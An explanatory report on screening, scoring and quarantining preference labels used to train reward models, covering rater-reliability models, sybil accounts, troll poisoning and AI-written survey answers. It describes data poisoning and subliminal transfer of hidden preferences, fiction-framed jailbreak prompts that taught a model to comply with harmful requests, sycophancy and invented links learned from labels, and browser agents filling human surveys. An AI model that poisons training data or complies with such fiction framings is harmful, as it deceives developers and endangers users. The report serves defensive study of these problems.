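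Movva and colleagues compared the ten leading features or rules from each method on five datasets. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 rules from Inverse Constitutional AI. The rules also missed the preference for unsafe answers in the LMArena data. The comparison comes from the developers of one of the methods, but each method found some preferences that the other missed. Findeis and colleagues caution that different constitutions may explain the same labels equally well, so a developer shouldn't take the rules as the raters' actual reasons.

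By default, their method also discards any rule that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs. This keeps the constitution general, but it would hide most rare and specific problems. In the earlier example, questions about borrowing money made up 0.5% of the dataset.

### Do the slices predict what a model will learn?

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model picks up the preferences in its training labels. They predicted what a model would learn from Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo family of open models, then trained a model on it and compared the result with their predictions. Their sparse autoencoder is applied to the model's activations before it trains on the labels, so the autoencoder's features represent distinctions the model already makes.

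One version of their method groups pairs whose answers cover similar subjects, ignoring which answer won. For each group and each cluster of related features, it then calculates:

Δ = average of u inside the group − average of u outside it

Here u is positive when the features appear more in the chosen answer and negative when they appear more in the rejected one. Subtracting the outside average removes tendencies common to the whole dataset. For example, chosen answers may be longer and so contain more of almost every feature.

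A Welch test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally, shows whether Δ is larger than chance would explain. In a big dataset even a trivial difference can pass this test, so in Goodfire's research, Bhalla and colleagues also divide Δ by its standard deviation and treat 0.2 as a small effect and 0.8 as a large one. They then split the data in half and drop any result that changes sign between the halves. This check is lenient, because a difference produced entirely by chance would keep its sign half the time.

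To test the predictions, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on Dolci with DPO, and the frequency of each cluster of features in its answers was measured before and after training. The predicted changes accounted for about 90% of the variation in the measured changes (R² of 0.9). This is a strong result, but the test prompts also came from Dolci, so it is weaker evidence of how the model would behave on questions unlike those in the dataset.

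The other version, from Bhalla and colleagues, groups similar prompts first and then examines what raters rewarded within each group. If raters in one dataset often choose refusals, a developer needs to know whether they do so for dangerous requests or for harmless questions about, say, medicine. Grouping by prompt can also find much smaller slices. The prompt groups often contain about 0.1% of the data, while the rarest feature Movva and colleagues describe for LMArena appears in about 1% of pairs. But the predictions were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that many groups were too small to change the model noticeably.

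One of the alarming slices found in Dolci taught the model to comply with unsafe requests. Standard safety tests confirmed that models complied with harmful requests more often after training on Dolci. They also refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* traces much of the damage to prompts that present a harmful request as fiction. In one such prompt, the model plays a rogue AI in a world without ethics and has to find a drug dealer.

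Another slice favored answers with links to help resources on sensitive subjects. After training, the model supplied many more links, and almost all of those the researchers checked were invented. A third slice contained pseudo-profound questions about physics, where the preferred answers praised the user. General tests of sycophancy hardly changed after training, so nobody would have noticed this problem without the slice. Raters, or the models used in their place, had also rewarded fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, a preference that developers are unlikely to have written a test for.

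Goodfire is building the method into a commercial product. Ai2, which develops OLMo, describes part of the project as tracing a known regression to its source. Finding the cause of a known problem is easier than predicting one, so the unexpected slices are better evidence that the method can find new problems.

### Predicting behaviour from a whole dataset

Every method so far relies on differences that a person or a language model can describe, but some datasets can change a model without containing anything suspicious. To demonstrate this effect, called subliminal learning, researchers instruct one model to love pandas and have it write something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences. A second model trained on those numbers then names the panda as its favourite animal more often.

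In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects from the dataset and a model that had not yet trained on it. Their datasets contained answers for the model to imitate, not preference labels, so the results may not carry over directly. People and language models had screened the examples for any mention of the hidden preference. Two obvious checks, a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, found nothing, even though the researchers had told GPT-4o about subliminal learning and what to look for.

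Their own method runs every training example through the model and records its activations, the internal numbers at each layer, at the last token. A token is a word or part of a word. The method averages these activations over the dataset and then adds the average to the model's activations while it answers a test question:

new activation = old activation + α × dataset average

The model's parameters stay the same, and α sets the strength of the effect. If the altered model names the panda more often than the original, the method predicts that training would also make the model name it more often. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers for each question.

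These are the results for Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, as the percentage of answers that mentioned each target:

| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom are close. For Reagan, the method predicted a modest increase, but training made him the answer almost every time. For New York, it got the direction wrong. Training on ordinary data also cut mentions of New York, to 0.8%, so most of the fall probably came from fine-tuning itself and not from the hidden preference. Adding an average to the activations can't reproduce that kind of side effect.

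Wang and colleagues also used the method to predict whether harmless-looking data would make the model less safe. It correctly predicted an increase in unsafe answers for all four datasets they tried, but its estimates of the size of the increase were unreliable. For general instructions with no safety content, it predicted that the share of unsafe answers would rise from 40.8% to 52.1%, but the actual share after training was 44.9%.

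The choice of α is another weakness. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which a developer couldn't identify without already knowing the answer. They also describe a rule that could be used in advance, which is to take the largest α at which the model still writes coherently. This rule leaves little room for error, because with the Reagan data, mentions of him peaked at about 20% when α was 2, and the model began to produce repetitive nonsense when α was 3.

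The method is faster than training. On one graphics processor, predicting the panda effect in Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds, while training took 2,519. For Google's Gemma-3-12b-it, prediction took 708 seconds and training took 7,371. The method can also work from very few examples. An average over only four of the 8,747 Reagan examples raised mentions of him from 9.4% to 15.6%.

Four examples were enough because every example in the dataset carried the preference. Quarantined data would usually mix biased and ordinary examples, and Wang and colleagues did not test such mixtures. If only one example in a hundred carried the preference, its contribution to the average would be a hundredth as large. Because the method uses an average, it scores the dataset as a whole and can't identify the examples responsible, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work. A developer could split a suspicious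 dataset by source and score each part, but that would help only if the harmful examples came mostly from one source.

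## How is a source of labels judged trustworthy or not?

Splitting a dataset by source helps only if the developer can tell which sources deserve suspicion. The developer can compare a rater's answers with other raters' answers or with answers the developer already knows. The developer can also check how long the rater takes, whether she passes attention checks, and whether she repeats the same click. Finally, the developer can investigate who or what the source is by looking at the account's owner and history, the vendor that supplied the rater, and the chain of custody, meaning everyone who handled the labels.

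Agreement with other raters, working speed and account history can each be misleading signs of trustworthiness. A careful rater may disagree with everyone else, an honest one may work fast, and an account with a clean history may have a new owner.

### Estimating the truth and the error rates together

The developer usually knows neither the right answers nor how reliable each rater is. Knowing the answers would make it easy to count each rater's mistakes, and knowing each rater's reliability would make it easy to weight the votes to find the answers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed a way around this problem in 1979, when they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers.

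Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table showing how likely the rater is to give each answer for each possible correct answer. For example, a rater checking for harmful content might catch 90% of harmful responses but also flag 30% of harmless ones. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) also describes a simpler "one-coin" version, in which each rater is equally accurate whatever the correct answer is.

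The method alternates between two steps. It first estimates the probability of each possible right answer k to an item:

P(k) ∝ π(k) × C₁(k, vote 1) × C₂(k, vote 2) × …

Here π(k) is how common k is overall, and C₁(k, vote 1) is the entry in the first rater's table for k and the vote she cast. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. The method then uses these probabilities to recalculate every rater's table, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

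Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each judge six pairs of answers. Ana is careful and gets all six right, while Ben and Cleo are guessing, but the developer doesn't know this. The last column shows the one-coin estimate after one round:

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A, 95% |
| 2 | A | A | B | A | A, 83% |
| 3 | B | A | B | B | B, 83% |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | B, 83% |
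| 5 | A | B | A | A | A, 83% |
| 6 | A | B | B | B | A, 56% |

The calculation starts from the majority vote. Ana agrees with the majority on five of the six pairs, and Ben and Cleo agree with it on four each. Their estimated accuracies are therefore 5/6, 4/6 and 4/6, so the odds that a vote is right are 5 to 1 for Ana and 2 to 1 for each of the others. If A and B are equally common, these odds multiply. On pair 6, Ana's vote gives odds of 5 to 1 for A, and the other two votes together give odds of 2 × 2 = 4 to 1 for B. The combined odds are 5 to 4 for A, so the estimated label is A even though the majority chose B.

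In the next round, each rater's accuracy becomes the average probability that their answers were right. This gives 81% for Ana and 57% for Ben and Cleo. The probability of A on pair 6 rises to 71%. After several more rounds, Ana settles at about 80%, and Ben and Cleo at 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss.

The estimate that Ana is 80% accurate deserves little confidence. If Ben and Cleo are guessing, their answers provide no evidence about whether hers are right, so any accuracy for Ana would fit the data equally well. The method can check a rater only against other raters who aren't just guessing.

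### Three other scores based on answers

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) assumes that a rater either gives the right answer or spams on each item. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) estimate the probability θ that each rater isn't spamming and the answers she tends to give when she is. Suppose a rater has a θ of 0.6 and always chooses A when she spams. If the right answer is B, she chooses B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time, and if it is A, she always chooses A. Her vote for A therefore multiplies the odds of A by only 1/0.4, or 2.5. Under this model, her vote for B means that B is right, because she never chooses B when she spams.

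Hovy and colleagues assume that raters who try are always right. They admit this is false, but the assumption keeps the model simple enough to fit without any known answers.

Average Cohen's kappa is simpler still. For two raters,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and a rater's score is her average κ with everyone else. This score can be unfair when one answer is much more common than the other. If two raters each call 95% of answers safe, chance alone would make them agree 90.5% of the time. Real agreement of 92% then gives a κ of only 0.16.

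CrowdTruth scores each rater by multiplying their agreement with the combined answer on each item by their agreement with the other raters. A rater who scores 0.8 on the first measure and 0.6 on the second gets a worker quality score of 0.48. Disagreement on an ambiguous item lowers a rater's score less than disagreement on a clear one, and the opinions of better raters count for more.

Hovy and colleagues compared several scores with raters' true accuracy on three tasks from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Experts had already answered the same questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score tracked accuracy perfectly:

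| Score | Does one sentence imply another? | Which event came first? | Which meaning does a word have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Average Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| MACE | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The MACE figures come from a version that assumes most raters either nearly always try or hardly ever do. Without that assumption, the correlation on the last task was 0.44. The gain in label accuracy was smaller. On the first task, MACE recovered 93% of the right answers, compared with 90% for majority voting. When MACE labeled only the three-quarters of items with the highest confidence, accuracy reached 98%, so a developer could accept those labels and hold the rest for review.

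Hovy and colleagues also object to the common practice of removing the raters who agree least with the others. Removing the worst outlier always raises agreement, so the practice has no natural stopping point until only one rater is left.

The scores do much worse on real spammers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found only two suitable public datasets that had kept the spammers' answers: DICES-350, which contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and a survey of Mechanical Turk workers. Other quality checks had marked 19 of the 123 raters in DICES-350 and 40 of the 207 in the survey as spammers. Keeping every rater in the survey would classify 81% of them correctly, and none of the three scores beat that at any cutoff. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa beat keeping every rater only when they removed fewer than a tenth of them.

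Most spammers' answers looked like everybody else's. The few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, whereas these scores work best at detecting random clicking. A rater who always picks the most popular answer often agrees with other people, so the scores can rank a spammer above someone who sincerely disagrees. The people who marked the spammers for the benchmark could also have been wrong about some of them.

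For preference labels, a developer should also record which answer appeared on the left. If the website shuffles the order, a rater who always clicks the left answer will seem to choose at random unless someone checks the positions.

### When several accounts act together

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out what the Dawid-Skene model assumes. Each item has one right answer, each rater behaves in a constant way, and the raters' errors are independent of one another. MACE also assumes a single right answer and independent spamming. CrowdTruth and kappa have no such formal model, but they treat agreement as a sign of quality, which makes sense only if people who agree have reached their answers separately. (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens relax the assumption of a single truth in *NUTMEG* (2025), which uses raters' backgrounds to preserve systematic disagreement.)

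Suppose Ben opens two more accounts and enters his six answers from all three. His answers now win every majority vote. The first estimates give Ben's accounts an accuracy of 100%, Ana 50% and Cleo 33%. Ana, the only careful rater, is rated no better than chance, and the model treats Cleo's votes as evidence for the opposite answer. Further rounds don't help, because the model treats answers from a rater with 100% accuracy as certain. Software usually smooths the estimates to keep them below 100%, but Ben's accounts would still have the highest.

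Multiplying the raters' odds causes trouble when the raters are not independent. If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time and all choose the same answer, that answer is right about 93% of the time. If one person owns all three accounts, the shared answer is still right only 70% of the time.

Such accounts are called sybils. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) warns that when sybils share random answers, a platform may reject the honest workers who contradict them. This can happen even if Ben only wants to be paid three times.

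Shared mistakes are better evidence of sybils than shared answers, because two careful raters will agree whenever both are right. If two independent raters each get 20% of two-way choices wrong, they make the same mistake on about 4% of them, while two accounts that copy each other do so on 20%. Over 50 choices with known answers, that is about two shared mistakes for the independent raters and ten for the copying accounts. But raters with a shared preference, such as for long answers, also make the same mistakes, so the developer needs other evidence before accusing anyone.

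### Questions with known answers

Known-answer questions, also called gold questions, let the developer measure a rater's accuracy without relying on other raters. If a rater must get at least eight out of ten right, a rater guessing between two options passes about 5% of the time, and a rater who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time.

Known answers can also give Dawid-Skene a better starting point than a majority vote. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes a project in which only two raters, both language models, classified code comments. Because two raters who disagree have no majority, the researchers used 400 labels from people to set the initial error rates.

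A rater who can recognise the test questions can answer those carefully and be careless or dishonest on the rest. This is easier for someone who runs many accounts (Sybils), because they see more batches of work and can notice which questions recur. *Social Turing Tests* (2012), a study of using crowds to find fake social-media profiles, recommends mixing the test questions in at random and replacing them periodically.

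Checking a source with fresh questions doesn't stop trust earned on one topic from carrying over to others. Suppose the app maker's employee labels 1,000 pairs, 20 of which concern his company's loan app. He is right on 90% of the other 980, but on those 20 he always chooses wrongly, in favour of the app. His overall accuracy is 88.2%, so he would pass almost any check. Dawid-Skene would put the odds that he is right at about 7.5 to 1 on every pair, including the 20. His vote for the app would outweigh the opposing votes of two people who are each right 70% of the time, since their combined odds are only 5.4 to 1.

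A rater who labels most topics honestly but lies about one breaks the assumption that raters behave consistently. A developer can estimate accuracy separately for each topic, but 20 labels give only a rough estimate. Known-answer questions seldom cover the topics that matter here, because they need answers that nobody could reasonably dispute. Developers therefore tend to write them about arithmetic or plain facts rather than about whether to borrow money. These questions test attention and skill, so a patient liar can pass them.

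### Behaviour and identity

An attention check is a question that tells the rater what to click. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of how people label posts about well-being, put three of these in every batch of 30 posts and discarded a batch if the rater failed two. With only two options, someone clicking at random would pass half the time, so the rule works better over several batches. About one random clicker in a thousand would pass ten batches in a row.

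Speed is another common signal. A rater who judges two long responses in three seconds can't have read them, although a slow rater may have just left the page open. Fleisig and colleagues recommend combining timing, past acceptance rates and test questions with the raters' answers, because checking the answers alone had missed many spammers.

A good account history was weak protection in a recent experiment. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. They admitted only people with an approval rate above 98%, but 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants shared a block of internet addresses with another participant, while nobody on Prolific did. Xu and Malkin read this as a possible sign of coordination. Colleagues in one office could produce the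 same pattern, so it is a reason to compare those accounts' mistakes, not proof that one person owns them.

A developer that buys labels from a vendor needs to know who did the labeling as well as whom it paid. If the vendor used a subcontractor, or a worker lent her account to a relative, the record of past quality describes someone else's work.

### Meta's helpers and trolls

In 2022, Meta let the public talk to a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 and rate its messages. Some users wanted to improve it, and others wanted to teach it bad behaviour. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how to learn from the helpers and ignore the trolls. Their classifier, with 128 million parameters, is small by today's standards, but the study's design is still useful because they knew exactly which labels were false.

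Ju and colleagues took messages that crowdworkers had marked as safe or unsafe and divided them among simulated users, about ten messages each. Helpers labelled their messages correctly, and ordinary trolls reversed 80% of the labels. The researchers trained a classifier on 200 messages, half of them from trolls, and tested it on 1,000 clean ones. Its error rate was 31%, compared with 4% when it was trained with helpers alone.

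To find the false labels, the researchers trained a model on part of the data and used it to predict the labels in the rest. One filter removed each label that contradicted the prediction. Another removed everything from any user whose labels contradicted the predictions too often. A third removed everything from the worst users, then removed the contradicted labels of everyone else.

They tried several kinds of troll. The hardest to handle was the "gaslight troll", who submits only unsafe messages that are difficult to recognise and marks them all safe. These were the error rates:

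| Filter | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| By label | 19% | 31% |
| By user | 23% | 38% |
| By user, then by label | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter did best against ordinary trolls because they mislabel repeatedly, and ten suspicious labels from one user are better evidence than one. Removing whole users discarded too many good labels, since even these trolls labelled correctly a fifth of the time. All three filters did worse than no filter against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the data held no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the classifier could not learn that the trolls were wrong. Someone who supplies nearly all the labels on a rare topic has the same advantage.

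Another of their filters gives each label a score:

score = α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other labels)

Trust in a label is the probability that the classifier gave to the user's choice. With α at 0.5, a label's score gives equal weight to its own trust and the average trust of the user's other labels. A label with a trust of 0.4 therefore scores 0.65 if the others average 0.9, but 0.35 if they average 0.3. A cutoff of 0.5 would keep the label in the first case and remove it in the second. Counting the user's other labels protects both a reliable user who makes an unusual choice and the app maker's employee.

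Ju and colleagues also tried this score on 527 messages that real people sent to BlenderBot 3. Taking the user into account again let the score identify more of the bad messages for the same number of false alarms. However, the test covered rude or nonsensical messages, not dishonest ratings.

Meta tested the idea on real ratings the following year. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The model was 80.7% accurate at predicting whether people would call a message good. Removing users who contradicted the model too often raised this to 82.0%. Training instead on about 23,000 judgements from paid crowdworkers gave 88.8%, and combining these with the filtered ratings gave 89.2%. Paying for a smaller set of labels therefore helped far more than filtering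 the free ones. The comparison favours the crowdworkers somewhat, because other crowdworkers supplied the test answers.

The real ratings also contained less trolling than the simulation. When users liked a chatbot message, crowdworkers also rated it as good 92% of the time in ordinary conversations and 81% of the time in conversations with many offensive messages, so people who swear at a chatbot may still rate it honestly.

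Later work has moved from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to what users write next. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 186,000 such reactions. Users often reacted badly when the chatbot had correctly refused a request, so negative reactions are poor evidence on safety questions. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that positive reactions were rare, and that the prompts behind them were slightly more toxic than average. Judging each user's honesty wouldn't correct either problem, because these users are sincere.

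### Raters who paste in AI-written answers

A paid rater can now hand the task to a chatbot. In a survey run in July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin suspected four of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%) of doing this. In two other Prolific groups of 50, they suspected one person (2%) when the survey was longer and no one when they asked people not to use AI, but neither difference from the original 8% was statistically significant.

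The researchers flagged anyone who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words of outside text, pasted something for every written question, or admitted to using AI. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% admitted to using AI. Nobody on Prolific did, including those who had copied and pasted.

The suspects' written answers also differed from other people's. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspects wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people wrote "round" or "circle". Of the 46 suspects, 16 wanted to have dinner with a scientist, compared with one person among everyone else. Response time didn't help identify the suspects, who if anything took longer.

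Xu and Malkin never learned who had used AI, so their rates are estimates of suspected use. Someone who writes in another program and pastes the result could be mistaken for an AI user, while someone who shows a chatbot a screenshot and uses it for one answer would go undetected. The chance that a flag is correct also depends on how many raters use AI. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 8% of raters use AI, only 61% of those flagged will have used it, but if 84% do, 99% will have.

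Other researchers report the same uncertainty. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. This counts researchers, not answers, and some of the other 56 may have missed them. Those who noticed relied mostly on writing style and unusual speed, and 39% of them had refused to accept the workers' submissions. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate human answers from AI-assisted ones in this kind of work. (Nine of the researchers admitted using AI to fill in the survey.)

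Trying to prevent AI use can also make answers worse. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, their estimate of AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the answers were now useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

These rates all come from written answers. A preference label is a single click, so it has no writing style or pasted text to examine. A developer also can't assume that the same share of raters would use AI for it, since guessing might be quicker. "Whose Assessment of Distress?" describes one of the few checks that still applies. The study's labelling page recorded when a rater selected and copied the text of a post, and the researchers discarded that label. Asking raters to justify some of their choices in writing would let developers check style and pasted text again.

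An AI-assisted label can be correct, and on a factual question the chatbot may well be more accurate than the rater. But a developer who pays for human opinions gets a model's opinion repeated many times instead. Xu and Malkin found that the suspects' written answers were much more alike in meaning than other people's. If a hundred raters consult the same chatbot, their errors are no longer independent, and Dawid-Skene would rate them as more reliable for agreeing, just as it did with Ben's three accounts.

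Browser agents are AI systems that operate web pages themselves, so their users don't even need to copy and paste. Xu and Malkin found no sign of them in their 2025 data, so in February 2026 they tested three on the survey. Google's Gemini refused all 90 times. Anthropic's Claude completed 35 of 90 attempts, but none of the 30 in which the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30 such attempts. Agents that finished the survey nearly always said they were AI if asked. Claude's typing produced no keyboard signals, which for now can help identify it. Xu and Malkin did not test agents whose users had told them to lie about being AI.

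## What is done with labels once they are quarantined?

A flag is rarely enough to determine whether a label is bad, so the developer needs somewhere to hold suspect labels while investigating them and a way to decide what to do with them afterwards.

### Holding and recording the labels

New labels arrive in batches and go into a store that the training software can't read. Each batch should come from one source, over a short period, under one set of instructions, so that the developer can withdraw a bad batch without disturbing the rest. A larger batch gives a more reliable test, but the developer loses more good labels if it fails.

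The record of where each label came from has to survive later edits. On 22 May 2025 the NSA (2025), the American signals intelligence agency, released guidance called *AI Data Security* with other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend logging the origin of all data, and every step it goes through, in an append-only database, where nobody can overwrite an entry (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). If a reviewer reverses a label, the reversal becomes a new entry with the reviewer's digital signature, and the original stays in place.

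The agencies also recommend checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file. Changing one label from 0 to 1 changes the code, so a mismatch shows the file has changed. An intruder who can replace both the file and its checksum would escape notice, but can't forge a signature without the signer's secret key. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

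These measures protect labels from tampering after the rater gives them, but they don't show that the rater was honest. In the earlier example, the app maker's employee's votes for the loan app would pass every checksum, since nobody altered them after he cast them.

The agencies write in their guidance that suspicious data "should not be stored", which conflicts with quarantine because it would leave the developer with nothing to investigate. A sensible reading is that suspect labels should stay out of the training database. The developer can still keep a separate copy, and will need one to restore labels that turn out to be good.

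The most detailed official account of who should check the labels is a Chinese national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025). It explicitly covers preference labels and lists data poisoning among the risks it addresses. Under the standard, raters give the labels, reviewers check them, an arbitrator decides when several raters disagree, and a supervisor samples everyone's work. Nobody may both give and review labels in the same task. For every correction, the organisation must record the old and new labels, the names of the rater and the corrector, and the times of both entries.

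Such a log can also be used to check the reviewers. For example, if most of the labels one reviewer reverses favour refusals, the entries will show it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden tampering with AI systems, lists insiders among the main threats, so the people with permission to change labels need watching as much as the raters do. The record should also keep the original votes alongside the arbitrator's ruling, because a split vote may reflect a real difference of opinion.

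A limit on each source's share reduces the harm from a bad source that nobody has noticed. For example, the 500 labels about borrowing money have a margin of 100 against the loan app. If no new source may supply more than 10% of the labels on a topic, the app maker can add at most 55, which leaves a margin of 45 against the app. A 10% limit on the whole dataset would not protect the topic, because 10% of 100,000 labels is 10,000, or 20 times the number of labels on borrowing money. The limit also has to apply to whoever controls the accounts, or Ben can get around it by opening more of them.

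Finally, the log should record which models each batch helped to train, because deleting a batch doesn't remove its effect from models already trained on it. If a batch turns out to contain bought votes, the developer has to find every reward model trained on it and every language model trained with those reward models, then decide which to retrain.

### Testing a batch by training on it

The most direct admission test, "reject on negative impact", comes from research on spam filters. The test is to train a filter with and without a new message, and discard the message if it makes the filter worse at sorting mail already known to be spam or legitimate.

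For preference labels, the developer trains one small reward model on the labels it has already admitted and another on the same labels plus the new batch. It then tests both models on trusted comparisons. These should be different from the validation set used to compute the influence scores, or the test will overstate how well the developer's cleaning worked.

Suppose there are 1,000 trusted comparisons. The model trained without the batch gets 700 right and the model trained with it gets 685, a fall of 1.5 percentage points. The two models disagree on 95 pairs. The model without the batch is right on 55 of these, and the model with it is right on the other 40. The standard error of the difference, using the formula from the earlier vendor comparison, is about 0.97 points.

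The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4 points to a gain of 0.4, so the batch may be harmless. With 4,000 comparisons and the same proportions, the interval would run from a fall of 2.5 points to a fall of 0.5, which would be good evidence of harm. Chance also affects each training run, so the developer should repeat both runs several times with different random starting points.

If the cutoff for rejecting a batch is any fall in measured accuracy, a developer will reject about half of the batches that have no real effect. Requiring clear evidence of harm will let in many slightly harmful batches, and ten that each lower accuracy by half a point could together lower it by five points.

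Trial training also misses harm on topics that the trusted comparisons cover little or not at all. If borrowing money makes up 0.5% of these comparisons, as it does in the training data, only five of the 1,000 concern it. If training on a batch made the model get all five wrong, accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point, well within the margin of error. The developer has to identify in advance the topics on which someone has a motive to cheat, and test each separately.

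Some harm appears only when batches combine. Suppose the app maker spreads 200 votes over five batches. Each batch contains 40 votes for the app, which on its own would reduce the margin against the app from 100 to 60. A developer who tests each batch against the original data will therefore see a reward model that still marks down the app, and will admit all five. Together they turn the margin into 100 in the app's favour. Adding the batches one at a time gives a different result, because the third batch tips the balance. The developer might then reject that batch and keep the first two, which are equally bad. Retesting the whole admitted set at intervals, and removing each batch from it in turn, would expose more of this. (Training many models on separate parts of the data is another defence, and some versions come with a mathematical guarantee.)

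The test can also reject good labels. A batch of sincere labels will lower the score if the people who wrote them hold views the trusted panel doesn't share, just as Bob's labels counted as errors when judged by Alice's standard.

### Seven treatments compared

What the developer should do with a flagged label depends on why it looks wrong, which is usually uncertain. The earlier example of 50 raters, 40 of whom chose a numbered list and ten of whom chose plain text, shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose four of the ten dissenting labels are slips and six are sincere, so 44 of the 50 raters, or 88%, really prefer the list. Suppose also that 40 of the labels come from vendor X, whose raters chose the list 36 times, and ten come from vendor Y, whose raters chose it four times. A reward model with a single parameter would then predict the following:

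| Treatment | List against plain text | Predicted preference for the list |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 40 to 10 | 80% |
| Delete the four slips | 40 to 6 | 87% |
| Reverse the four slips | 44 to 6 | 88% |
| Give all ten dissenting labels a quarter weight | 40 to 2.5 | 94% |
| Delete all ten | 40 to 0 | close to 100% |
| Use a noise-corrected loss, assuming 10% error | 40 to 10 | 87.5% |
| Exclude vendor Y | 36 to 4 | 90% |
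| Tag each label with its vendor | 36 to 4 and 4 to 6 | 90% for X, 40% for Y |

Deleting or reversing labels works well only if the developer can tell mistakes from sincere opinions. Deleting all ten dissenting labels gives a worse estimate than leaving them in, because it removes six sincere opinions along with four mistakes.

Reversing a label is riskier than deleting it, because the developer is claiming to know that the other answer was better. Min and colleagues had people judge the 100 most suspect length labels again, and 47 were wrong and 38 were right. In a simple vote count, keeping those labels would move the margin nine votes in the wrong direction, and deleting them would leave it unchanged. Reversing them would move it nine votes in the right direction but would make 38 correct labels wrong. Reversal makes more sense for a group of labels that plainly contradicts the developer's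 policy, as when Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 LMArena votes against refusals.

Expert relabelling costs more but avoids guessing which labels are slips. The expert should judge the pair without seeing the original choice. On a question of fact, the expert's answer can replace the old label. On a question of taste, it only adds one more opinion, and an expert who liked lists might change all ten labels to match that preference. Sending the pair back to the original rater is a better way to find a slip in those cases.

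A lower weight limits the damage if the suspicion is right and keeps some of the information if it is wrong. It does badly in the table because the developer applied it to every dissenting label, whatever the cause. The developer could instead give vendor Y's labels half weight on both sides. The totals would then be 38 to 7, giving a prediction of 84%.

Noise-tolerant training leaves every label in place and changes the loss function. Suppose each label has a chance ε of being the reverse of the rater's real preference. The corrected loss is:

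corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss of the recorded label − ε × loss of the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

Take a pair in which the reward model scores the truly better answer one point higher, with ε at 0.1. The ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label is right and 1.31 if it is reversed. The corrected losses are:

- right label: (0.9 × 0.313 − 0.1 × 1.313) / 0.8 = 0.19
- reversed label: (0.9 × 1.313 − 0.1 × 0.313) / 0.8 = 1.44

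Nine labels in ten are right, so the average corrected loss is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1.44 = 0.31, the loss that a clean label would have given. The errors cancel on average, even though nobody has identified any of the wrong labels.

The correction depends on ε, which the developer has to estimate. In the list example, an ε of 0.1 gives a prediction of 87.5%, very close to the truth. An ε of 0.2 gives 100%, because the formula then attributes all ten dissenting labels to error, which erases the minority even though no labels are deleted. The formula also assumes that labels are reversed at the same rate for every pair, so it can't correct for raters who all favour long answers, or for 200 votes for a loan app.

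A gentler method, label smoothing, changes the minus sign in the formula to a plus and drops the division. It stops the model from becoming too confident but moves the prediction in the opposite direction. With ε at 0.1, the model would predict a 74% preference for the list, which is further from the truth than before.

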